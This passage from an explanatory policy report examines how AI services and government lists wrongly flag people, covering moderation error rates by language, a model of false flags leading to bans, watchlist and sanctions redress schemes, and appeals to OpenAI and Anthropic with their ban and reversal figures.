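In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 of the 21 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed by September 2022. It dropped plans to give users more specific reasons for strikes and to track hate speech by the group it targets, citing other priorities. Meta expects dialect routing to reduce errors but gave no error rates from before or after the change. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*, a summary of press reports, internal documents showed no measure of precision for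 Hebrew enforcement. Meta replied that Hebrew-speaking reviewers and auditors check its accuracy. Without comparable figures for Arabic and Hebrew, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap remains.

### Error figures in European transparency reports

European law could fill some of this gap for AI services. The Digital Services Act requires online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Under the template in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024), services report accuracy, precision and recall (the share of actual breaches that the software finds), and the largest services break these figures down by each official EU language.

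OpenAI and Anthropic have so far reported under the rules for smaller services, which don't require a breakdown by language. OpenAI gave no error rate in the written part of its report for 2024. It said that a new moderation model, announced in September 2024, scored 42% better than the old one on an internal test and improved in 98% of the languages tested. In ten languages, including Chinese, Polish and Vietnamese, the new model did better than the old one did in English.

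OpenAI's statement describes real progress, but it leaves out how the new model's Polish compares with its English. If the old model scored 50 in English and the new one scored 60 in Polish and 85 in English, the statement would be true, but the new model would still score 25 points lower in Polish than in English. Scores for whole languages also don't show how a model handles dialects.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* again contains no error rates and refers readers to separate data files. Anthropic does the same in its overview for May to December 2025, which covers only some features of Claude, and adds that the template doesn't always suit a service like Claude. On its website, Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals but doesn't break them down by language.

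The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and OpenAI must meet the additional obligations by January 2027. It is uncertain whether these include reporting accuracy figures by language, because the Act places that requirement on very large platforms, a separate category, and because the designation is for search, while most misuse flags arise in ordinary conversations.

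Even a full breakdown would cover only the EU's 24 official languages. It would include Khalil's Portuguese but not his Arabic. It would also leave out Turkish, Russian, Persian and Chinese, although millions of people in the EU speak them. Under the template, companies may also describe how errors vary between demographic groups "where possible", so a company could report on other languages there.

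### From false flags to a ban

OpenAI's 2024 report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and can contribute to closing the account. A small difference in wrong flags can grow large in a system like that. Suppose a company bans an account at its fifth flag, a number invented for this example, and that a user sends *n* harmless messages, each with the same independent chance *p* of a wrong flag. The chance of a wrongful ban is

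P(ban) = 1 − Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>4</sup> C(n, k) p<sup>k</sup> (1 − p)<sup>n−k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* messages out of *n*. The sum is the chance of getting four flags or fewer. With 1,000 messages, a user whose language has a false positive rate of 0.1% faces a 0.4% chance of a ban. At 0.3%, the chance is 18%. The first user can expect one wrong flag and would need four more than that to lose the account. The second can expect three and needs only two more. A threefold gap in flags has become a fiftyfold gap in bans.

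The number of flags allowed also matters:

| Ban at | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.3% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 flags | 26% | 80% | 3 to 1 |
| 5 flags | 0.4% | 18% | about 50 to 1 |
| 7 flags | 0.008% | 3.3% | about 400 to 1 |

A more lenient rule, like the one Facebook adopted for its read-only restrictions, makes both users less likely to be banned. The second user's chance of a ban falls from 80% to 3.3%. But the ratio between the two users' chances rises, because the first user almost never gets a run of seven accidental flags. A company that looks only at the ratio would think the change had made things worse.

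Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that a few long requests caused most of the changed decisions. Translating one of them into Turkish raised the share of actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. A user working on that task would collect many flags in an afternoon. If wrong flags always came in bursts of five, with the same average rates as before, one burst would be enough for a ban, and the chances of a wrongful ban would be 18% and 45%.

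Errors can also concentrate on particular people. Suppose one user in ten writes in a dialect, or about a subject, that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the time, and it never wrongly flags anyone else. The group's average error rate is still 0.1%, but nearly all of the affected users reach five flags, so the company wrongly bans about 9.7% of the group. If three in ten users in the other group are affected in the same way, that group's average is 0.3% and the company wrongly bans 29% of its users.

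In both cases the gap between the groups shrinks towards the original factor of three, but many more harmless people lose their accounts. Treating flags as independent therefore probably exaggerates the ratio and understates the number of wrongful bans, at least where a company counts every flag. A company could avoid much of this by counting a burst of similar flags as one.

Human review can reduce wrongful bans or widen the gap between languages. Suppose reviewers dismiss 90% of the wrong flags in English, but only half in a language they read poorly. The rates of wrong flags that count towards a ban become 0.01% in English and 0.15% in the other language. If errors are independent and five flags lead to a ban, the English speaker's chance of a ban falls to less than one in ten million, while the other user's is still about 1.8%. OpenAI's 2024 report says that trained staff typically review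 the violations that can lead to account closure, but it doesn't say which languages those staff can read.

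## How well has redress worked for people wrongly matched to these lists?

When human reviewers miss a mistake, the person affected has to ask for a correction. Airports, banks and governments have handled such requests for two decades. Most can clear someone whom software has confused with a listed person, but the clearance seldom applies elsewhere. People whom a government has listed by mistake have a harder time getting the error corrected, and many never learn they are on a list.

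### Tests for a redress scheme

Suppose Omar Khalil flies to a conference in San Francisco, and border officers question him for three hours because they think he may be the listed Umar Khaleel. These questions show how much a redress scheme can do for him:

1. Does anyone tell him that a list caused the delay?
2. Can he learn the reasons?
3. Does someone who had no part in the original decision review it?
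4. Is there a deadline for an answer?
5. Will the correction still hold on his next trip?
6. Does the correction reach other organisations that use the same list?

The second and third questions matter most if Khalil himself is on the list. If he has only been confused with Khaleel, his birth date should settle the matter, and he doesn't need to know why the government suspects Khaleel. But if a government has listed Khalil by mistake, his passport only confirms the match. He then has to answer an accusation without knowing what it is, and the agency that made it may be the one judging his reply.

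### Clearing a name at the airport

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened its Traveler Redress Inquiry Program, known as DHS TRIP, in 2007. The TSA runs it for people, including foreigners, who have had trouble at airports or borders. To apply, Khalil would fill in an online form about what happened and send a copy of his passport.

According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), most applications have nothing to do with the terrorist watchlist. DHS TRIP sends those that might involve it to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which was called the Terrorist Screening Center until March 2025. The center's redress office checks whether the applicant is on the list. If so, it consults the agency that nominated them and decides whether to keep them on the list.

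If screeners have confused Khalil with someone else, the TSA adds him to its Cleared List. US Customs and Border Protection can separately create an override record so that officers don't send him for extra questioning over the same match. DHS then writes to him. It may tell him that it has made any necessary changes to his records and give him a seven-digit redress number to enter whenever he books a flight.

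GAO says that travellers on the Cleared List who use their redress number correctly should not be delayed by being mistaken for a listed person. Travellers therefore have to prevent the error themselves by remembering the number for every booking. The number doesn't help at a bank, or in a country that uses its own list. It probably does little during a traffic stop either, because US police check the watchlist through a different system.

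GAO did not report how often the TSA or border officers stopped cleared travellers again. The TSA surveys people who have used DHS TRIP, but GAO had to recommend that it regularly analyse the answers and use them to improve the service. DHS TRIP has a sensible way to prevent repeat errors, but there is no published figure for how well it works.

### What GAO's 2025 figures count

GAO analysed about 20,000 applications that US persons (citizens, nationals and permanent residents) made to DHS TRIP between 7 December 2021 and 30 September 2023. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom screeners had mistaken for someone on it. Many of the others had been selected for a random search.

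Of the 289 applicants, 171 were on the list and their status did not change. The government removed 88 from the list and moved nine to a less restrictive part of it, for example from the No Fly List to a list for extra searches. The remaining 21 had never been on the list but were falsely matched to it.

Those 21 must be a very small share of wrongly matched travellers. Applying the 2012 and 2013 error rates of Secure Flight, the TSA's matching system, to 2006 passenger numbers gives roughly 10,000 to 17,000 wrongly matched domestic trips a year, or about 18,000 to 31,000 over the 22 months that GAO studied. To account for even the low estimate, each of the 21 applicants would have had to take more than 850 of those trips. The estimate is rough and includes foreigners, and some regular travellers already had redress numbers, but so large a gap is hard to explain unless most wrongly matched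 people never apply. Many probably don't think a short delay is worth filling out a form, and others may not know that a list caused it.

The figures also don't measure how many people are on the list by mistake, because people choose whether to apply and the applicants are not a representative sample. Suppose the list contains 5,000 US persons, 500 of them wrongly listed. If 15% of those 500 apply and 4% of the others do, there will be 75 wrongly listed applicants and 180 rightly listed ones, so 29% of applicants are wrongly listed. Now suppose 2,000 of the 5,000 are wrongly listed, but only 4% of them apply, compared with 6% of the others. Then there will be 80 wrongly listed applicants and 180 rightly listed ones, so the share is 31%. The 30% whom the government removed in GAO's figures could come from either list.

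Removal doesn't always mean that the original listing was a mistake. GAO gives three ways a person can be on the list without good reason: the information against them may turn out to be false, an agency may have accidentally put a harmless traveller's details into a suspect's record, or the listing may have been right at first but circumstances have changed, for instance because the person has cut ties with a suspect. GAO didn't break the 88 removals down by cause. In the 171 unchanged cases, the agencies still believed in the listings, but that doesn't mean an outsider had checked them.

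GAO's count leaves out foreigners, so Khalil's case would not have appeared in it, even though he could apply to DHS TRIP. Government figures disclosed in a lawsuit, *Elhady v. Kable*, put the watchlist at about 1.2 million people in 2017, of whom only about 4,600 were US persons. GAO's public report also omits the number and make-up of US persons on the list, because agencies considered that information sensitive. Nobody outside the government can therefore tell whether people with Muslim names apply more often, or whether the government removes them from the list as readily as others.

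GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, and each agency agreed with those it received. Several addressed gaps in the scheme, which had no overall time limit for answering applications about the watchlist and no regular review of the 2007 interagency agreement that governs redress. The National Counterterrorism Center, which keeps the classified records behind many listings, had no written procedures reflecting the redress rules.

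By August 2025 the agencies had carried out one of GAO's 24 recommendations. DHS's intelligence office had begun monitoring how long it took to handle redress requests about people DHS had nominated. The rest were still open. GAO does not track them on the public report's page because it made them in a restricted version five months earlier.

A member of the House of Representatives introduced the *Terrorist Watchlist Data Accuracy and Transparency Act* the day after GAO published its findings. The bill would require DHS to check the quality of its nominations before sending them to the Threat Screening Center, and would require yearly audits of nominations of US persons. BillTrack50 (2025), a site that tracks legislation, recorded no step beyond the bill's referral to committee.

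### What lawsuits changed

Until 2014, DHS would not tell people who had been denied boarding whether the No Fly List was the reason. Thirteen US citizens and permanent residents challenged this redress procedure in *Latif v. Holder*, and in June 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled it unconstitutional. She reasoned that a ban on flying is a serious loss of liberty, and that people could not contest it without notice and some account of the reasons. That October, the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list.

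The government then added two stages to the process for US persons on the No Fly List. They still begin with an ordinary DHS TRIP application after an airline has refused to carry them. In the second stage, they can ask the government to confirm their status and, where possible, explain it, and they can send evidence in reply. In the third, the head of the TSA can keep them on the list, remove them, move them to a lower list, or send the case back to the Threat Screening Center.

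GAO found that only nine US persons asked for reasons between December 2021 and September 2023. The government moved one of them to a lower list, and the other eight cases were still open when the period ended. One person used the third stage, and the government closed that case without removing them.

Nine cases are too few to tell whether the new stages produce better decisions, but they do show that a person can wait a long time for an answer, because the government sets itself no deadline. The four remaining *Latif* plaintiffs also challenged the new procedure, arguing that the government had withheld some of its reasons and given them no chance to question witnesses. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled that the process they had received was sufficient.

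The plaintiffs in *Elhady v. Kable* could usually fly, but said that agents repeatedly searched, questioned and detained them because they were on the watchlist. In September 2019 Anthony Trenga, a federal judge in Virginia, ruled for them and held that the redress procedures for the whole watchlist were inadequate. Had the ruling stood, it would have extended notice and reasons to many more people than *Latif* did.

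The Fourth Circuit, the appeals court for Virginia, reversed the decision in March 2021. It held that delays and searches at airports and borders did not take away a liberty that the Constitution protects, since travellers have no right to a journey without inconvenience. It also rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the listing had damaged their reputations, partly because the government had not made their status public. Similarly, 6,332 people could not sue TransUnion because nobody outside the company had seen their alerts. In both cases, secrecy made errors harder to discover and weakened the claims of people who did discover them.

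Yonas Fikre's case tested whether the government could end a lawsuit by taking the plaintiff off the No Fly List. Fikre, a US citizen from Portland, Oregon, said FBI agents in Sudan told him he was on the list and offered to get him off it if he informed on his mosque. He refused and was later imprisoned in the United Arab Emirates, where he said guards tortured him at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013. Three years later the government took him off the list and asked the courts to dismiss the case because he could now fly.

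In March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in *FBI v. Fikre* that the government had not ended Yonas Fikre's lawsuit over the No Fly List by taking him off it. A defendant who stops the challenged conduct has to show that it can't reasonably be expected to start again. An official had declared that the government would not put Fikre back on the list "based on the currently available information", but Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that this did not rule out listing him again for the same kind of conduct, such as attending a particular mosque. The government can therefore no longer expect to end every such case by removing the plaintiff from the list. However, the Court did not decide whether the listing had been lawful, and it gave Fikre no right to the reasons for it.

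The clearest proven mislisting is that of Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University. Police arrested her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. The government let her fly to Malaysia but then revoked her student visa. After a trial, Judge William Alsup found in January 2014 that an FBI agent had nominated her to the No Fly List by mistake in 2004. The form asked him to tick the lists she should not be on, but he filled it in the wrong way round and left the No Fly List unticked.

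By the time Judge William Alsup ruled, the government had admitted that Rahinah Ibrahim was not a threat. Alsup compared a wrong entry to a bad credit report that never goes away, because other agencies copy it into their own databases. He ordered the government to find and correct the copies. It took nine years and a lawsuit to discover the mistake on a form that had caused the problem. Her 2005 application to the TSA program that preceded DHS TRIP had not uncovered it.

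### The case for secrecy

The government generally refuses to confirm or deny that a person is on the watchlist. According to GAO, this is because a suspect who learns of a listing may work out how investigators found them, who informed on them or which associates are being watched. The suspect can then change their behavior, avoid detection and destroy evidence. The FBI tells local police not to reveal a person's status during a traffic stop for the same reason.

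DHS can't easily exempt harmless people from this policy. If it told every unlisted applicant they were not on the list, anyone who received a vaguer answer would know they were on it. A terrorist group could have ten members apply and then choose the unlisted ones for its next operation.

This argument for keeping quiet is strong when the person has noticed nothing, but much weaker when an airline has turned them away, because they already know that something is stopping them from flying. Since the *Latif* ruling, the government has accepted this for US persons but still doesn't offer foreigners the same confirmation. Travellers who are searched on every trip fall in between. They may suspect that they are listed, but they can't be sure because some searches are random, and an official answer would remove that doubt.

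Secrecy also doesn't explain the lack of deadlines, since an agency can finish a review in 60 days without telling anyone what it found. Nor does it rule out an independent reviewer with permission to see classified evidence, which judges already read in private. The government could object that outsiders lack the expertise to weigh intelligence, or that each extra reader increases the risk of a leak, but these objections are about the drawbacks of outside review, not about tipping off a suspect.

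According to GAO, people have also tried freedom-of-information requests, letters to members of Congress, complaints to inspectors general and lawsuits. Officials told GAO that these generally don't change or reveal a person's status. A lawsuit can still prompt a review if the person has also applied to DHS TRIP, because the Threat Screening Center then gives agencies ten days to send any new information that might affect the listing.

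The lack of notice extends beyond airports. In a later report on state and local police, GAO recommended that the FBI find out how consistently officers report encounters with people on the watchlist. If officers don't report a stop, the Threat Screening Center may never learn that one of them confused a driver with someone else.

### Clearing a false match on a sanctions list

OFAC's list is public, so Khalil can look up Umar Khaleel, read the entry and see that it describes another man. The difficulty is convincing each company that screens him. OFAC's guidance for companies sets out how to check a possible match:

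1. Make sure that the match is with OFAC's list and not with another list in the same software.
2. Compare what the two names refer to. If the customer is a person and the entry is a ship or a company, there is no match.
3. See how much of the name agrees. If only one of two or more names does, such as the surname, there is no match.
4. Compare the full entry with everything known about the customer, and collect more details if many are missing.
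5. If several details still agree, call OFAC.

The third step would have cleared the couple in Roseville who could not buy a treadmill because the husband's first name was Hussein. The fourth would have cleared Sergio Ramirez at the car dealership, since his birth date matched neither listed man's.

The fourth step is harder when a list entry has no birth date, or when the company doesn't have one for the customer. A bank can phone the customer and ask, but an online service with millions of sign-ups may find it cheaper to refuse. It also has a reason to refuse under US law, because OFAC can fine a company up to hundreds of thousands of dollars per violation for dealing with a listed person, even unknowingly. A company that wrongly turns away a harmless customer usually loses only that customer's business.

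OFAC gives companies guidance on how to reach a correct answer, but Khalil has no right to one. He has no general right to learn that a match caused a refusal, no deadline he can enforce and no certificate to show the next company. Banks may also stay silent because federal law forbids a US bank from telling a customer that it has reported their payments to the government as suspicious.

People have a firmer remedy when a bank has frozen their money. Under OFAC's rules on mistaken identity, they can write to OFAC, describe the payment and explain why they are not the person on the list. OFAC then decides whether to have the bank release the money. The rules set no deadline for the decision, and they don't cover people whom a company refused to serve without freezing their money.

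People falsely matched on a credit report have the strongest protection, though only in the United States. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses credit because of a report has to tell the applicant and name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can see the file for free and dispute an error. The agency then has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if the applicant sends more information during that time, and must delete whatever it can't verify. If the applicant asks, it must also tell anyone who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years for a job application, about the deletion.

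The 2010 ruling in Sandra Cortez's case established that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers OFAC alerts, so a person can now dispute an alert like any other entry in a credit report. The correction applies only to one agency's files. Someone who corrects an alert with TransUnion has to do it again with Equifax and Experian if they supply the same warning, and the correction doesn't affect a bank or online service that screens names itself.

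These rights also depend on the agency's conduct. The file that TransUnion sent Ramirez left out the alert, so anyone who relied on it would have concluded that there was nothing to dispute.

### Getting off a sanctions list

A person who is really on OFAC's list can't use any of these remedies, because the match is correct. They have to petition OFAC for removal, mainly by arguing that there was never enough evidence for the listing or that the circumstances behind it no longer apply. They can also offer to make changes, such as resigning from a company or selling their share in it.

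OFAC aims to send its first questions within 90 days, but it has no deadline for a decision. The office that listed the person also decides whether to remove them. After that, the petitioner can go to federal court, where judges consider whether OFAC acted reasonably rather than deciding the case themselves. OFAC can show the judges classified evidence that the petitioner never sees.

OFAC says it removes hundreds of names a year, but those totals don't measure how often it corrects mistakes, because they include people who have died and people removed because US policy changed. In June 2025, for example, it removed more than 500 names when the United States ended its Syria sanctions programme, and few, if any, of those removals had to do with whether the original listings were right.

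The United Nations has a more independent system for one of its lists, which covers people and groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in 2009, after courts had begun to object to the old system. In 2008, for example, the EU's highest court ruled that European governments could not freeze the money of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed since 2001, without telling him the evidence against him and letting a court review it.

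According to the United Nations, the Ombudsperson handles a petition by gathering information from governments, talking to the petitioner and writing a report for the committee of Council members that controls the list. The report sets out the main arguments and recommends whether to remove the name. The rules normally allow four months for gathering information and two for the dialogue, and the Ombudsperson can extend each by up to two months.

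The committee decides whether to follow the Ombudsperson's recommendation, but the voting rule favours following it. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the listing ends 60 days after the committee has considered the report unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the full Security Council. Up to 2024, the committee had never overturned a recommendation.

By September 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases through this process, granting 71 requests and denying 31 (United Nations, 2024). About 70% of petitioners got off the list. By comparison, 36% of the US persons in GAO's figures who were on the watchlist were removed or moved to a lower part of it.

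An independent reviewer may account for some of that difference, but the comparison can't prove it. The UN figure covers 14 years and a few hundred names, and people with weak cases may be less likely to petition. The Ombudsperson also considers whether there is enough reason to list the person today, so a former al-Qaeda supporter who has left the movement can be removed even if the original listing was correct.

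Governments decide how much of their evidence to share with the Ombudsperson, and a petitioner may not learn all of it. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021, saying the office's arrangements did not protect the Ombudsperson's independence. The UN filled the post in February 2022 with Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia.

People on other UN lists can't use the Ombudsperson. They write to an office called the Focal Point, which for most of its history did little more than pass requests to governments. In 2024 the Security Council gave it more power to gather information and talk to petitioners. The Focal Point also accepts letters from people whom a bank or government has confused with someone on the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and passes those letters to the committee that oversees the list.

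Political decisions can change the list much faster than petitions. After Ahmed al-Sharaa's forces overthrew Syria's government and he became president, the UN removed him from the list in November 2025 and the Al-Nusrah Front, the armed group he had once led, in February 2026 (Security Council Report, 2026). An unknown person who is wrongly listed has no such influence and depends on a petition.

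### How far a removal travels

After removing a name, the UN updates both the separate list and the consolidated one that many governments and companies use, and announces the change publicly. Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* is a local copy of such a notice, issued in June 2025 after an Ombudsperson case. A shop in Nassau can therefore learn of the removal if it checks for updates.

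Removal from the UN list doesn't automatically remove someone from national lists. The UN committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after a petition to the Ombudsperson, but the United States kept him on OFAC's list until November 2014. During those two years, an American company would still have broken the law by serving him.

The table applies the tests to each scheme. The schemes in the first, fourth and fifth rows are for people wrongly matched to a list, and the others are for people who really are on one.

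| Scheme | Notice | Reasons | Independent review | Deadline | Lasting correction | Reaches other screeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHS TRIP, after a false match | Rarely explicit | No | No | None overall | Yes, with redress number | TSA and border officers |
| DHS TRIP, US person on the No Fly List | Yes, after refusal to board | Sometimes, in part | Only in court | None overall | Yes, unless listed again | US agencies using the watchlist, if they correct their copies |
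| DHS TRIP, others on the watchlist | No | No | Only in court, rarely | None overall | Yes, unless listed again | As above |
| OFAC match at a bank or company | Up to the company | Up to the company | No | None | Up to the company | No |
| OFAC alert on a US credit report | Yes, if a lender refuses credit because of it | Yes, the file itself | Only in court | 30 to 45 days | Yes | Recent recipients, if asked |
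| OFAC removal petition | Yes, public list | In part | Only in court | None | Yes, unless listed again | All users of OFAC's list |
| UN Ombudsperson | Yes, public list | In part | Yes, by recommendation | Yes, for most stages | Yes, unless listed again | UN members, but not their own lists |

The last column matters most to people with commonly confused names, because companies that use the same list tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten companies use similar software to screen everyone in two groups of a million people against OFAC's list. In group A, 20,000 harmless people have names that match an entry, and in group B 1,000 do. If each company has to clear each person separately, group A needs 200,000 clearances and group B needs 10,000. If one clearance counted everywhere, the totals would be 20,000 and 1,000. Group A would still need 20 times as many clearances as group B, but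 each wrongly matched person would need one instead of ten.

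## What can a wrongly blocked AI user do?

A user can appeal if OpenAI or Anthropic closes their account by mistake, but the same company decides the appeal and doesn't promise an answer by any particular date. The appeal procedures are written for people who have had an account, so it is unclear how someone rejected by a sanctions check at sign-up could contest the refusal.

### Appealing to OpenAI

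OpenAI lets users contest warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures. The email announcing the decision contains an appeal link. Users who can't open the email can fill in a web form, and those who never received the email have to contact support.

When a user appeals a warning or account closure, OpenAI asks for their ID, an explanation of why the decision was wrong and, if a stranger may have used the account, the dates and the steps taken since. This would help Khalil contest a mistaken misuse flag, because he could explain that the records his code was copying were his own. The list doesn't include a birth date, the detail that would clear him of a false match.

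OpenAI's help page says the notice of an account closure contains the reason. Its moderation page says only that OpenAI "may" notify users with details and reasons. In a forum thread titled *Account Deactivated*, a user denied doing what the deactivation email alleged and asked how to disprove an accusation they didn't understand. OpenAI's support staff replied that the appropriate team had reviewed the account, that the outcome stood and that they could say nothing more about it.

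In its report on 2024, OpenAI said that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures, but it didn't say whether a different person made the original decision. OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending plainly unfounded notices.

What happens to a blocked user's data and money depends on where they live. Khalil lives in Lisbon, so OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply to him. They require the company to act "reasonably and objectively" when it closes an account. OpenAI must also make reasonable efforts to warn him first so that he can export his conversations, unless it believes leaving the account open would cause damage. He can get a partial refund if he cancels within 14 days of a purchase, and he can sue in Portugal. The terms also refer him to the European Commission's online dispute platform, which closed in July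 2025.

A user in Brazil or India has weaker formal rights. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), payments are non-refundable unless the law requires a refund, and users must take most disputes to private arbitration individually. They can still use small claims courts, and they can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account. OpenAI limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Where local law allows that limit, someone who paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, no matter how much work they lost when their account was closed.

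### Appealing to Anthropic

A banned Claude user can appeal through a form that is visible only after logging in to the banned account. The user can also export their data or delete the account without contacting anyone, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. This access to data and deletion is more useful than advance notice, which a company can withhold from anyone it considers dangerous. If Anthropic has paused a whole organisation because of unusual activity, a member can request a review with one click.

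Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews the appeals. Anthropic says the same team designs and runs the detection systems behind the bans. The team is well placed to notice when a classifier keeps making the same mistake, but it is also judging its own work.

Anthropic sets no time limit for replies and warns on its help page that they are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch. Its older *Account Ban Appeal* form carried almost the same warning, so long waits may be normal. The form asked for a name, email addresses and a message in a single box.

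ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination*, a summary of Anthropic's terms, says the company can close an account without giving notice or reasons and doesn't refund prepaid fees if the user broke the terms. A wrongly banned subscriber therefore has to win an appeal to have a claim to a refund.

### Refused at sign-up

If a sanctions check mistakes Khalil for the listed Umar Khaleel before his account opens, he has no Anthropic account to log in to and no closure email from OpenAI. He can still contact support. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists an AI chat interface as the contact point for European users and also gives a US telephone number.

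On the same page, OpenAI asks people to write in English and says it will translate messages in other languages with internal tools and answer in English. The request appears beneath instructions for government authorities, so it may not apply to ordinary users. Good free translation software has made it easier to appeal in a second language, but a person accused of cyber abuse has to explain technical work precisely, and a reviewer reading a translation may miss the point that would clear them.

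### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic publishes worldwide totals every six months. The table covers three of these periods and adds the overturn rate, the share of appeals that reverse the decision. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from the campaign site No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, which copied them from Anthropic's page.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
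|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

Between late 2025 and early 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. The totals don't show whether the overturn rate tripled because Anthropic made more mistakes, because its reviewers became more lenient, or because it undid one large batch of wrongful bans. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the reversals in a period belong to the appeals from that period. If replies were slow, thousands of appeals from early 2026 may still have been waiting when it compiled the totals.

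### Why bans rose in 2026

Anthropic hasn't explained the increase. It may have begun counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 its page listed only Usage Policy violations as grounds for enforcement, but by January 2026 Anthropic had added breaches of its terms of service and its Supported Region Policy. However, the January page listed only 1.45 million bans, so the added grounds can't explain the jump unless Anthropic started enforcing those rules much more strictly afterwards.

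EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that Anthropic expanded its detection and enforcement in August and September 2026, after the period with 11.4 million bans had ended. The total for the second half of the year could be even higher.

The share of bans that led to an appeal hardly changed, from 3.6% in late 2025 to 3.5% in early 2026. If the extra bans were mostly fake accounts that software created in bulk, that share should have fallen, because nobody would normally appeal for those. Either the new bans hit real people about as often as the old ones did, or the people running fake accounts now automate their appeals too.

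Some of the banned customers were real and spent a lot. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It also warned that banned users may return through replacement accounts, so one person can account for several bans.

### How many bans were wrong?

Suppose Anthropic never reinstates anyone it was right to ban. The number of wrongful bans is then

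W = R / (a × c)

where R is the number of reversals, *a* is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *c* is the share of those appeals that succeed. For early 2026, R is 42,000, but nobody outside Anthropic knows *a* or *c*.

If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.37% of all bans. If a quarter of them appealed and half of those won, there were 336,000, or 2.9%. If only one in 20 appealed and half of those won, there were about 1.7 million, or 15%. The lowest figure is unlikely, since some people will have opened a new account or switched to another chatbot instead of appealing.

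Counting fake accounts also makes the figures in the table's last column too low as a guide to mistakes about real people. If 9 million of the 11.4 million bans were of fake accounts, the 42,000 reversals would be 1.75% of the bans of real people.

Comparing how many bans a company reverses for each group can mislead people about which group it wrongly bans more often. Suppose a company wrongly bans 10,000 people who write English fluently and 10,000 who don't. If 40% of the fluent writers appeal and 60% of them win, the company reverses 2,400 bans. If 20% of the others appeal and 40% of them win, it reverses 800. A regulator who looked only at reversals would conclude that the company made three times as many mistakes about fluent writers, when it made the same number about each group. Even if Anthropic broke down its 42,000 reversals by language or country, nobody could tell from them which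 users it wrongly bans most often. To find out, someone would have to recheck a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed.

Overturn rates are also hard to compare between companies. According to the European Commission, online platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under EU law, but those decisions include deleted posts and hidden content as well as closed accounts. Anthropic's 10.6% overturn rate could mean that its bans are more accurate than the average platform decision or that its reviewers are harder to persuade.

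OpenAI publishes even less data that can be compared. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives worldwide totals for government data requests and child safety reports but not for bans or appeals. Its EU reports cover only the EU, and the 2025 report counts some warnings as suspensions, so its suspension figures include people who never lost access. Google said publicly in November 2026 that its account protections make mistakes in rare cases, but it didn't say how many.

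### Mistakes the companies admitted

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI wrote on its status page that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". It acknowledged this within two hours of first reporting trouble, according to Pingoru's timestamped copy of the updates, *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). OpenAI had restored access by that evening, then found more affected users, and declared the matter closed after almost 17 hours. It emailed the people affected and worked on their subscriptions and credits, but did not say what caused the suspensions or how many accounts were affected.

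That reply went to a user who had appealed and lost. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) described a rejection that seemed automatic and claimed that OpenAI then restored everyone who had waited instead of appealing. Support staff wrote that they could not reopen a final decision, even one made before the wider fix. OpenAI's forum staff disputed part of this, saying that the company had banned the account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed the case by hand.

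The staff may be right about this account, since Madbaron thought the ban had come on a Thursday and 5 June was a Friday. But the rule that support described is a problem either way. If a company discovers that its software was faulty, it most needs to recheck the appeals it has already rejected, because the reviewers may have relied on the same faulty signal. If rejections are always final, a user who appeals promptly could end up worse off than one who does nothing.

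Three weeks later, OpenAI reported another error that affected paying users and took about ten hours to fix (*Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription*, 2026).

In another case, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse" after the researcher reverse-engineered software (took it apart to see how it works). The company restored the account 11 days later and apologised, saying it had never banned reverse engineering, according to *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. A person eventually recognised the mistake that the software or the first reviewer had made.

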